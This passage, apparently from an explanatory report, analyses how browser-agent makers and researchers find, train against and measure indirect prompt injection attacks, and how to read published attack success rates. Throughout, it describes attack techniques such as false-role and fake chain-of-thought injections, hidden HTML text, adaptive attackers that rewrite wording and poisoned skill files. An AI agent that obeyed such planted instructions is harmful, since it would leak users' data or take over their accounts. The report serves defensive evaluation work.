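The team then checks whether it already knows the attack. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google does this for Gemini in its office apps. Google receives reports of attacks from human red-teamers, automated red-teaming, outside researchers and public disclosures. Staff reproduce each attack, check for duplicates, classify it by technique and impact, and assign it to an owner.

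Gavish gives no severity scale. A sensible one would combine the harm done, the number of people an attacker could reach and how often the attack works. The itinerary attack would rank high because anyone can post a review and the user can't take back a stolen itinerary. A review that only biases the agent's recommendation would usually rank lower.

The right fix depends on how urgent the attack is and where the weakness lies:

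| Fix | Speed | Best use | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a system rule, such as requiring approval for emails to new addresses | Fast, often a configuration update | An attack already in use | Extra interruptions or blocked tasks |
| Retrain the injection classifier | Slower | A family of injections with recognisable wording | New false alarms |
| Retrain the agent | Usually slowest | Injections that the agent obeys even in varied wording | Worse performance on ordinary tasks |

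A team can use more than one fix. For immediate threats, Google can block a text pattern through a configuration update, which is faster than retraining a model. This stops exact copies of the booking notice, but a bot could probably reword it to get past the block within a few attempts, so the team still needs a more general fix.

A single attack is not enough to retrain a model on, because the model could memorise it. Google uses a tool called Simula to generate variants of an attack, then keeps some for training and others for validation. According to Gavish, the new workflow increased synthetic data generation by 75%, but the amount of data is little evidence of how well the defences work.

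Before shipping a fix, the team reruns the original attack, the held-back variants, older attacks and a set of ordinary tasks. It includes older attacks because training on new ones can weaken resistance to them. A retrained classifier also needs a new threshold, since its scores may have shifted. Google measures the effect of a single change by running simulated attacks on apps such as Gmail and Docs with and without the new defence. Gavish publishes no results from these comparisons.

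After release, the attack stays in the test set to catch regressions. It no longer shows how the agent handles unfamiliar attacks, because the agent has trained on it or its variants.

### How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run the cycle

OpenAI called its cycle for Atlas a "rapid response loop". When the bot discovered a new class of attack, OpenAI trained updated agents against it, prioritising attacks that the current agent failed to resist. Engineers also studied records of successful attacks to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the model's input and other safeguards. If outsiders started using a new technique, OpenAI could imitate it and put it through the same process. The company didn't publish attack rates before and after its December 2025 update, or how long the update took, so it's hard to judge how fast or effective the loop was.

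Anthropic keeps a library of attacks from its own automated attackers, outside red-teamers and monitoring of real use. When a new attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library and uses it to train later models and safeguards. The library has to keep growing because a fixed set of attacks eventually becomes too easy, as happened with Anthropic's first browser test, which the company has retired.

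Google uses the attack success rate as a regression test for Chrome. According to Parker, this gives engineers immediate feedback on any change they make, and Chrome's automatic updates then deliver fixes quickly. Berschadski confirmed in August 2026 that automated systems were still testing the browser continuously.

Google was already doing this for Gemini before Chrome's agent launched. Google DeepMind (2025) explained that finding weaknesses by hand was slow and inefficient, especially as models changed quickly. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how the resulting system continuously ran adaptive attacks against Gemini, which Google then fine-tuned.

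Fine-tuning reduced the success rate of replayed attacks from 92% to 18%, but one adaptive attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time. After each fix, the bot therefore needs to develop new attacks against the new version, because replaying only the old ones could make the problem look mostly solved.

### How attacks changed between 2025 and 2026

An effective fix can become outdated as attackers change their methods. BrowseSafe++ helps measure this because it records when a deployed browser agent encountered each live injection. Chen and colleagues counted 30,552 distinct injections, dated each by its first encounter, and grouped them by attack type, placement on the page and attacker's goal. For example, one group might contain injections in users' posts that give the agent a false role in order to steal data.

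| Period | Distinct injections | New combinations | Combinations so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1,573 | 202 | 202 |
| October to December 2025 | 13,500 | 279 | 481 |
| January to March 2026 | 4,281 | 42 | 523 |
| April to June 2026 | 7,437 | 72 | 595 |
| July to 21 September 2026 | 3,761 | 19 | 614 |

A test set frozen at the end of 2025 would include none of the 133 combinations that first appeared in 2026. New combinations kept appearing while the number of injections collected rose and fell, so Chen and colleagues argue that collecting more injections doesn't alone explain the growth.

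That argument is weaker than it looks, because the running total can never fall and rare combinations would keep turning up even if attackers changed nothing. In 2026, the quarter with the most injections also had the most new combinations. New combinations appeared at a rate of about ten per 1,000 injections in each of the first two quarters and five in the third, so they may be getting rarer.

The changing mix of attacks is better evidence of drift. Attacks that give the agent a false role rose from 21.4% of distinct injections in late 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026, while attacks that work through several stages fell from 27.7% to 24.2%. Some of this may reflect changes in the sites the agent visited, but it affects the classifier's performance either way. False-role attacks are among those that models miss more often in Markdown, so as they become more common, average recall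 on Markdown can fall even if the classifier stays the same.

### Testing a classifier on attacks newer than its training data

If a builder splits a collection of injections at random, ones from the same week, or even the same attacker, can end up in both the training and test sets. Splitting by date is closer to real use, because a deployed classifier has to detect attacks that appeared after it was trained.

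With BrowseSafe++, for example, the builder could set the cutoff at the end of June 2026, leaving 26,791 distinct injections for training, threshold setting and an older test set, and 3,761 for a newer test set. The builder should use only the older pages to set the threshold, because using newer ones would leak information about later attacks into the classifier.

If someone copies an injection from March onto another site in August, the copy belongs with the older attacks. Dating each injection by its first appearance handles exact copies, but the builder should also remove near-copies of older attacks from the newer set. For a prompted frontier model, the cutoff has to be later than the end of the model's training data.

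The builder then compares recall on the two test sets. If recall were 95% on the older attacks and 89% on the newer ones, the classifier would have lost about six points in its first three months. The margin of error with 3,761 newer injections is about one point, so a six-point gap would be meaningful. Repeating the test with earlier cutoffs would show how recall declines over a longer period and help the builder decide how often to retrain.

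Chen and colleagues don't report such a test for BrowseSafe-Guard, so nobody outside Perplexity can tell from the published scores how quickly the classifier becomes outdated.

### What GPT-5.6 gained from training on GPT-Red's attacks

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks written by GPT-Red, and had used attacks from earlier versions of the bot since GPT-5.2. To check that the model hadn't just memorised them, Wallace and colleagues kept several kinds of attack out of its training.

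The researchers ran each attack several times against a defender and ranked the attacks by success rate. GPT-5.6 trained on the weaker half, and they tested it on the stronger half. This test is harder than one with a random split because the model has to resist stronger attacks than any in that part of its training.

They also held out one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and all of agentic coding, in which an agent works with files and programming tools. A model that had only learned what attacks look like in its training tasks would probably do badly on the held-out data.

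Across these held-out tests, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks, and 89% in the best result. That is real progress on attacks chosen to be difficult, but in the worst result nearly half still succeeded. Grading errors may account for a few of the failures.

In another held-out exercise, GPT-Red attacked each model from GPT-5.3 onwards in OpenAI's copy of the 2025 public competition. The ASR fell with each new model and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. The ASR is an average over attempts, so a persistent attacker could succeed in a larger share of the scenarios.

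The model improved most against fake chain-of-thought attacks, which were among the bot's best. In tests where the attack was part of the conversation itself, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. Training can evidently remove most of a specific weakness once a bot has found it.

Smaller experiments support letting the attacker keep learning. Wallace and colleagues trained some defenders against a fixed attacker and others against one that trained alongside them. The second group improved faster and ended up more robust, even when the fixed attacker could practise on its target.

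### AdvSim2Real: training in a simulated web

Few organisations can train on OpenAI's scale. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent with only 4 billion parameters and a simulated web. A "world model" predicts the page that would appear after each click, so the researchers don't have to build a working site for every task.

Training has two stages. In the first, one model writes form-filling tasks and earns the highest reward for those that the agent completes about half the time. The agent practises on these tasks without any attacks. In the second stage, an attacker adds one injection per task and earns a reward only if the injection makes the agent fail a task that it completed without it. The agent trains on these new attacks, along with attacks from earlier rounds and clean tasks so that it doesn't forget what it has learned.

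The researchers measured the share of 150 test tasks that the agent completed:

| | Before training | After clean tasks | After training on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.9% | 79.3% | 81.3% |
| Attackers trained alongside the agent | 48.1% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Kimi-K3 as the attacker | 23.0% | Not tested | 30.7% |

Training on attacks improved resistance without making the agent worse at ordinary tasks. But about two-thirds of the gain against the trained attackers came in the first stage, when the agent practised on clean tasks and had not yet seen any injections. A version that skipped that stage still reached 57.0% under attack, so the two kinds of training seem to have overlapping benefits.

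Kimi-K3, a frontier model that wasn't used in the training, is the most useful attacker in this comparison. After training, the agent completed more tasks under Kimi-K3's attacks, but still far fewer than the 81.3% it completed without an attack. The researchers didn't test Kimi-K3 between the two stages, so some of the improvement may come from general practice.

These figures measure whether the agent completed the user's task, not how often an attacker stole data or achieved some other goal. All the attacks took place in the simulator, which sometimes softened or omitted the injection, and a language model judged the results. The researchers tested the agent from the first stage in a real browser, where its success rate on clean tasks rose from 25.6% to 44.4%, but its resistance to attacks there remains unknown.

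### Overfitting and shared blind spots

An agent that trains against one bot can learn to resist only that bot's attacks, rather than injections in general. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* acknowledges that Google used the same attack algorithms for training and testing. GPT-5.6's result below 4% has a similar weakness, because GPT-Red both wrote the training attacks and carried out the test.

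In *AdvSim2Real*, the second stage of training raised completion by 5.8 points against the first-round attacker, but by only 1.1 points against the newest attacker, from the third round.

An attacker and defender can also share blind spots. GPT-Red started as GPT-5.5 and trained against other OpenAI models. If none of these models recognises a certain way of disguising an instruction, GPT-Red may never try it and the defending models may never learn to resist it.

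The rules of the training exercise can also exclude some attacks. GPT-Red can edit only one website in a browsing task, so the exercises would never include an attack split between a hotel review and a page on another site, with each part harmless on its own.

The best protection against overfitting is to keep at least one capable attacker out of training. This could be a bot built on another company's model, such as Kimi-K3 in *AdvSim2Real*, or a group of people. If the outside attacker's ASR stays high while the training bot's falls, the agent is probably overfitting to the training bot. Developers can then train on the outside attacker's successes, but they will need a new outside attacker for the next test.

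### The cost of continuous testing

Searching for attacks takes more agent runs as the agent improves, because a bot like BrowseSafe-Adapt uses all 64 attempts on every task it can't break. Its test of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite took about 10,000 runs, or 1,024 tasks at an average of 9.73 attempts each. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the 710 tasks where the bot failed would alone have taken more than 45,000 runs.

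Replaying one saved attack per task takes only 1,024 runs. A team could reasonably replay saved attacks after every significant change, and run a full search before each major release and at regular intervals in between. It can also concentrate the full search on the most harmful goals, such as sending money or private data.

Training takes more compute. Wallace and colleagues describe GPT-Red's training as the largest documented safety training run for a language model. By contrast, one recorded round of the first stage of *AdvSim2Real* used two GPUs for just under 21 hours. Hashmi and colleagues didn't measure the compute used by the whole process, but a university lab or a small company could run a round of that size.

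### Bug bounties and outside red-teamers

Outside researchers can find attacks that a bot's training and rules don't cover, such as an injection combined with an ordinary software bug. Google pays up to $20,000 for demonstrated breaches of the security boundaries of Chrome's agent. Parker announced this in December 2025, and Berschadski gave the same maximum in August 2026. Google also holds live hacking events where invited researchers can attack features before release.

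A bounty aimed at serious breaches gives researchers less reason to look for injections that may not cross a security boundary, such as one that gets the agent to recommend the wrong hotel. The browser maker's own bot and staff still need to test for these attacks.

AI tools are also changing the economics of bug bounties. SecurityWeek reported that Google had overhauled its Chrome and Android programmes because more people were using AI to find vulnerabilities. The Android programme now prioritises flaws that are harder for AI tools to find, and strongly encourages researchers to include a proposed patch. According to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, Google said it would reduce some individual rewards for Chrome and Android but expected its total payouts to rise in 2026.

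If AI makes reports easy to produce, the security team will spend more time reproducing them and removing duplicates. It makes sense to pay people most for attacks that the company's own bot is least likely to find.

### What an organisation can test itself

A company that deploys someone else's agent usually can't retrain the model or its classifier, but it can test how the agent behaves on the sites its staff use. Many companies restrict agents to approved sites, though, so the agent can't open a test page hosted elsewhere. Lifting the restriction for the test would make the result less realistic.

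*IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool that avoids this problem. When the agent requests a page from an approved site, a proxy (a program between the agent and the web) inserts an injection into the page before passing it on. The site itself doesn't change. If the browser scans pages after they arrive, the test also covers the vendor's classifier.

The tool has 820 attack texts from six published collections. The tester can put each one in an HTML comment, in invisible text or in an ordinary-looking paragraph, at any of six positions on the page. That makes 14,760 combinations, so it's best to start with a small sample that covers the main types of attack. The tester should also run the same tasks without injections, to tell successful attacks from ordinary mistakes.

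Many injections are instructions to send data to an outside address. IPI-proxy's tracker records any request the agent makes to a test address, so the company can detect when such an attack succeeds without access to the agent's internal records. The tracker doesn't detect when the agent sends an email or gives a biased recommendation, so someone also needs to review the agent's actions and answers.

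A successful attack is a clear warning, but a run with no successes is only weak evidence of safety. The attack texts are public and don't adapt to the agent, and the vendor may already have trained on them. Some combinations also don't apply to certain agents. For example, an attack hidden in an HTML comment can't reach an agent that reads only screenshots. The paper reports no attack rates, so a company has no published results to compare with its own. If the browser runs on the vendor's servers, the company may be unable to route the browser's traffic through the proxy.

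The tester should use dummy accounts with invented data, because the sites are live and a hijacked agent could send a real message or delete a real record. The tester should also specify which addresses the proxy may alter, because by default it matches every address.

A company can repeat the same sample every month and whenever the vendor announces a new model. If an attack succeeds, the company can report it to the vendor and reduce the agent's access while it waits for a fix. For example, administrators on Anthropic's Enterprise plans can limit Claude in Chrome to a list of approved domains, so they could take the affected site off the list until the attack no longer works.

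## Judging the attack rates that browser makers publish

Between August 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic published attack success rates for its browser extension ranging from 23.6% to zero. Better defences explain much of the fall, but the tests also changed, and the rate for one model, Claude Opus 4.5, more than doubled from one test to the next. Published rates are therefore hard to use without knowing how the maker measured them.

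### Questions to ask of any rate

| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| Which attacks did the test use? | Known attacks give low rates, because the maker may have trained on them |
| How many tries did the attacker get, and could they revise? | A low rate after one try can become a high one after 100 |
| Is the rate a share of attempts or of tasks? | One success in 100 tries at a single task is 1% of attempts but 100% of tasks |
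| Which safeguards were on? | Some users run the product with fewer |
| Who or what graded the results? | When real successes are rare, a few grading errors can outnumber them |
| What happened to ordinary tasks? | An agent that refuses to do anything has an attack success rate of zero |

The number of attacks matters most when a maker reports zero. If none of n independent attacks succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as roughly

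upper limit = 3 ÷ n

with 95% confidence. A test of 100 attacks with no successes is compatible with any true rate up to about 3%, and even that limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test.

### Anthropic's figures for its extension

| Published | Model | No safeguards | With safeguards | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% | The pilot's own test |
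| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment |
| August 2026 | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% with the November 2025 probes | Stronger attacks from professional red-teamers |
| August 2026 | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% with newer probes and the action check | The same stronger attacks |

The 1.4% is the share of attacks that succeeded, not an attacker's chance of success against a given user. Anthropic based each of its November figures on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so 1.4% means 31 to 45 successes. At 100 attempts per environment, the attempts would cover only 22 to 32 environments, or a few more if some attacks never reached the model. The published rate would be the same whether the successes all came from one environment or were spread across every one.

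Attack rates can look very different when counted by scenario instead of by attack. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) quotes a count by scenario from a later Anthropic system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model. Attacks succeeded in 49.36% of browser scenarios with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29% with Sonnet 4.6. In November, Anthropic had reported that 13.8% of attacks succeeded against Sonnet 4.5 without safeguards. The two tests may not be identical, but most of the gap between the Sonnet 4.5 figures probably comes from the different way of counting.

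Anthropic's rates for the extension in November 2025 and August 2026 also leave out attacks that never reached the model. Suppose a tester plants 200 injections, and the agent comes across 100 of them and obeys 10. This method gives a rate of 10%, although only 5% of the planted injections succeeded. Leaving out the unread ones is reasonable for measuring how well a model resists what it reads, but it makes models harder to compare. Anthropic notes that fewer attacks reached Opus 4.5 because of how that model behaved.

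### The same safeguards on two tests

In November 2025, Anthropic's improved safeguards cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 by about 83%, and against the three other models in that test by 80% to 86%. In August 2026, the company tested Opus 4.5 against the newer attacks, using the strongest safeguards available to it in November. Those safeguards cut the success rate by about 5%.

At least three other things had changed. The November attacks came from an automated attacker that combined techniques already known to work, while the later ones came from professional red-teamers. Opus 4.5 ran without extended thinking in November and with it in August. The November grading model was no longer available, so Anthropic used a more capable grader and reviewed successful attacks by hand, which produced fewer false positives.

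The change of grader probably doesn't explain the difference. If the old grader counted some failed attacks as successes, it presumably did so both with and without safeguards, which would have made the November improvement look smaller than it was. Extended thinking might have changed how Opus 4.5 responded to a probe's warning, but the published figures don't show whether it did. Chance can't account for much of the difference, since an 83% reduction would have brought the 17.6% down to about 3%.

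The attacks are the most likely cause. A probe trained on known techniques should do well against an attacker that combines known techniques, and less well against people looking for new ones. Anthropic has since expanded the types of attack its probes cover, which suggests the earlier coverage had gaps.

The pilot's safeguards had already shown a similar decline. In August 2025 they roughly halved the attack success rate. When Anthropic tested the pilot's configuration again in November, it cut the rate by about 22% for Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, and by less than 10% for Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Since both sets of safeguards did much worse on the later test, today's safeguards will probably do worse against next year's attacks than today's figures suggest.

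### Which layer brought the rate to zero

Without safeguards such as probes or action checks, the August 2026 attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5. The newer model therefore cut the success rate by nearly four-fifths. The two models used different thinking settings, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The newer probes and the action check took Opus 5 from 3.8% to zero. Anthropic reports the two together, so their separate contributions are unknown. The action check could have done nearly all the work. In Claude Code, which uses the same mechanism, 5.7% of synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders got past the check. If it missed the same share in the browser, the success rate would be

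3.8% × 5.7% ≈ 0.2%

or about one success in 460 attacks, and a test with a few hundred attacks would often show none. The newer probes may also have helped a great deal. But the separate result for probes on these attacks is the 16.7%, and it comes from an older version.

How much each layer contributes matters to anyone who uses only some of them. A user who chooses "Skip all approvals" has no action check, and a developer who builds a separate browser agent on Opus 5 starts with an attack rate closer to 3.8%. To measure each safeguard's effect, a tester needs to run the same attacks four times: with neither safeguard, with each one alone, and with both.

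With both safeguards on, attacks on Claude Fable 5 still succeeded 0.3% of the time. Anthropic checked these successes by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios. The 0.3% figure implies at least 286 attacks on Fable 5, because a single success among fewer would round to 0.4% or more. If Opus 5 faced a similar number, its measured rate of zero is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%.

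Anthropic's August announcement omits information a buyer would want. It has no figures for how many ordinary tasks the extension completes with every safeguard on, or for how often the action check blocks harmless steps. It also doesn't mention whether the test's attacks were kept separate from the growing library Anthropic uses to train its models and safeguards. If both contained similar attacks, part of the improvement would come from familiarity with the test.

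### Rates that come from other kinds of agent

Some widely quoted rates are for agents other than browser agents. VentureBeat, for example, reported figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's February 2026 system card. When the agent operated a system through a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards.

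The rates after 200 attempts are presumably the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. They match 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test may have had as few as 14 scenarios, in which case the safeguards protected only three more of them. Fourteen scenarios would be too few to judge how much the safeguards help. Some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of working, at least one would have worked in practically every scenario within 200 attempts, rather than in 78.6% of them.

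Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes an outside benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected from public competitions because they worked on several models. These are the shares of attackers who would succeed within a given number of attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
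| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack rate, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without safeguards specific to injection, while some of the other companies' models may have had extra protection.

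The benchmark covers coding, tool use and operating a computer through its graphical interface, but not browsing as a separate category. The graphical scenarios are the closest to a browser agent's work. Fable 5.1's attack rate after 15 attempts was 4.1% on those, compared with 0.3% on coding and zero on tool use. Quoting the overall rate of 1.0% for a browser agent therefore probably understates the risk.

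The same model's score can also change when the benchmark does. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave attack rates after 15 attempts of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5. By September, both rates had more than doubled, and the benchmark, as Anthropic described it, had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

Anthropic had also begun requiring outside testers to keep its misuse classifiers on, which sent 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model, Opus 4.8. The rerouting probably made little difference, since attacks succeeded in about 0.06% of the runs that Opus 4.8 handled and 0.07% of the rest. The harder set of attacks is a better explanation.

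The Gray Swan scores also probably understate how well an attacker would do by targeting one of the compared models directly. Anthropic points out that models attacked in the competitions tend to do worse, because some of the attacks were tailored to them. It leaves those models out, which makes the comparison fairer but means that every remaining score comes from attacks people wrote for other models.

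### What OpenAI and Google report

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol. That could mean the attack success rate fell from 40% to 20% or from 0.4% to 0.2%, and the difference would matter a lot to a company about to give the agent access to its email. The statement also compares two models, so it doesn't show how well a finished browser resists attacks with its other defences on.

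How the injection reaches the model also matters. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had low failure rates against injections sent directly through chat, but higher ones when attacks arrived through tools and outside content. Browser agents are mainly exposed to outside content, so a low rate for direct injections, or an average over both kinds, would be a poor guide to their safety.

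Google has described the design of Chrome's defences in detail, but Parker's account of them gives no attack success rates. Google DeepMind did publish rates for Gemini in 2025. SecurityWeek reports that an adaptive attack in an email scenario succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. The attack tested candidate injections, discarded the weak ones and refined the promising ones.

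This comparison is more useful than many because the attacker could adapt and the same method was used on both models. But Gemini 2.5 is an old model, and an email test can't measure what Chrome's classifier, critic and limits on sites would add.

Anthropic's system cards have a separate section on browser use. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 matched or improved on Fable 5 in all four environments it tested, including browsing. The November 2026 card for Fable 5.2 also covers injection in agentic systems, according to the contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so a buyer who wants Anthropic's most recent rates should start with that card.

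### Break-ins by outside researchers

The security firm Trail of Bits audited Comet for Perplexity and showed that prompt injections could extract private data from a user's Gmail. In 2026, another security firm, Zenity, demonstrated an account takeover through Claude in Chrome.

Each demonstration shows that an attack was possible on the version tested, but not how often it would work, because researchers choose their target, try as many approaches as they like and publish the ones that succeed. The maker may also have fixed the weakness since. But a demonstration can reveal a route that the maker's test never included, such as an unexpected connection between the browser and one of the user's accounts. An account takeover can succeed even if the maker reports a rate of zero on a fixed set of scenarios, either because the set was incomplete or because the defences were weaker when the takeover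 was demonstrated.

### An audit of academic attack rates

Academic studies often report much higher rates than browser makers do, but outsiders can struggle to reproduce those results. In June 2026, Saban examined six studies of attacks on agents that operate browsers or computers. By Saban's count, four of them tested now-retired models and didn't release the exact text of their attacks. Some of the four also tested models that are still available, so the problem is a little less severe than the count suggests. One of the six, MUZZLE, has public code, so a builder can at least use it to generate new attacks.

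Saban then wrote attacks by hand from the studies' descriptions and tested them against Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on mock websites for banking, email, shopping and similar tasks. None of the 140 multi-step attacks succeeded, which puts the true success rate for attacks of this kind below about 2.6%. In a small follow-up with Sonnet 4.6, the attacks failed even when the agent had standing instructions to follow any notices it saw on the page. The resistance therefore seems to come from the model's training rather than from a carefully written prompt.

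Saban attributes the gap between these results and the published rates mainly to the wording of the attacks. Several of the original studies used reinforcement learning or other automated methods to find wording that worked, which a person copying the general idea wouldn't reproduce. Newer models also explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Even on GPT-4o, an old model, Saban's single-step attacks succeeded only about 7% of the time, while two of the six studies had reported 86% and 98%. The comparison is rough because the tasks and the definitions of success differed.

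The results from BrowseSafe-Adapt support this, since its injections rarely worked until the bot had rewritten them. Saban also tried an automated attacker, which failed in all 100 episodes. But it only added random strings to the handwritten attacks, and it had just five tries at each combination of task and attack. A zero success rate from attacks like these is good evidence that copying known techniques by hand no longer works on these two models, but weak evidence that they would resist an attacker who can search for better wording.

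In 50 episodes with attacks in images, based on VPI-Bench, the agents still attempted the attacker's action in 1 of the 30 with pop-ups and 5 of the 20 with malicious text in the page's content. Login pages in the test environment stopped most of those attempts from going further, which might not happen in a browser where the user is already logged in.

Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did much worse as programming agents. Saban put malicious instructions in skill files, which tell an agent how to carry out a task, and the most effective attack succeeded every time against Sonnet 4.6 and 79% of the time against GPT-5.4. Developers have probably trained their models more heavily against attacks on web pages. A browser agent that also loads skill files or runs code needs separate tests for those abilities, because a low attack success rate on web pages may not carry over to them.

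### Has Opus 5 solved browser injection?

The Decoder's headline is based on a test reported in Opus 5's system card, where no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. As the article explains, auto mode was on during the test, which includes both the probes and the action check. Without them, the attack success rate was 3.7% for Opus 5 and 0.93% for Sonnet 5.

The reported progress is real. Opus 5 is far more resistant than Opus 4.5 to the same attacks, and Anthropic reported that, in its agent safety tests, Opus 5 had improved most in resisting injection. Saban's results and the Gray Swan benchmark, neither of which depends on the probes or the action check, also suggest that recent models resist known attacks well.

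But 129 scenarios are too few to establish that a problem is solved. By the formula above, no successes in 129 is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%. If the true rate were 0.5%, a test of this size would show no successes about half the time. At that rate, if 10,000 agents read a hotel review containing one of these attacks, it would affect about 50 users.

A persistent attacker is a bigger problem for the claim. Sonnet 5 had the lower of the two attack rates without safeguards, at 0.93%, but BrowseSafe-Adapt succeeded against it on nearly a third of tasks when allowed to keep revising its attacks. That test left out Anthropic's probes and action check. A much better test of whether Anthropic has solved the problem would run a similar attacker against the complete extension and report results for state-changing and answer-only goals separately.

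*FrontierBreach* is another reason to be careful with reported attack rates of zero. PromptArmor, the security company behind the benchmark, has a commercial interest in such findings. It says the benchmark includes successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, and is the only known benchmark with any on Gemini 4 Carbon. The benchmark covers office work in general, so it isn't direct evidence about browsers. But if the claim is right, other benchmarks found no successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon partly because those tests were limited.

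By August 2026, the attacks in Anthropic's own first test also had a 0% success rate against Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, even without probes or an action check, so Anthropic retired the test and used stronger attacks. The stronger attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time against Opus 5 without safeguards, and a few succeeded against Fable 5 with both safeguards on. The company still calls prompt injection "a moving target". The evidence supports a narrower claim than the headline's: with both safeguards on, recent Claude models stop nearly all the attacks Anthropic currently tests them with.
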